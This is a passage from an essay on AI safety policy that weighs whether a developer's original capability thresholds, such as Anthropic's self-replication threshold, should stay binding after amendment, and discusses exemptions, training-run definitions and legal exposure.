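But some old thresholds are wrong, and Anthropic's original self-replication threshold may have been one of them. If it had still applied to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model had met it, Anthropic would have had to delay the release by about seven months, until its ASL-3 safeguards were ready, possibly for no benefit.

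The case for keeping an old rule binding depends heavily on how often amendments that loosen it are merely convenient. Suppose that six in ten such amendments correct a real mistake and the other four are merely convenient. Binding the old rule is then worthwhile only if a convenient amendment does, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as delaying a good one. That seems likely for a threshold about catastrophic weapons, but it may not be for one that triggers some extra paperwork.

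The judge could reduce the damage by granting written exemptions, but a judge with that power is partly in charge of amending the rule, and a developer would start lobbying for exemptions instead of rewriting the text. The developer would also need to define when training begins, because companies often build several products on one original training run and could otherwise keep an old run going for years to preserve a favourable rule. A stricter version therefore has to apply immediately. Somebody still has to decide whether an edit counts as stricter, because some edits, such as Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold, are stricter in one respect and looser in another.

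A developer that put this clause in its legal framework would be much easier to sue than a rival that promised "appropriate" safeguards. It would have to accept that disadvantage voluntarily, unless regulators required its competitors to be equally specific.
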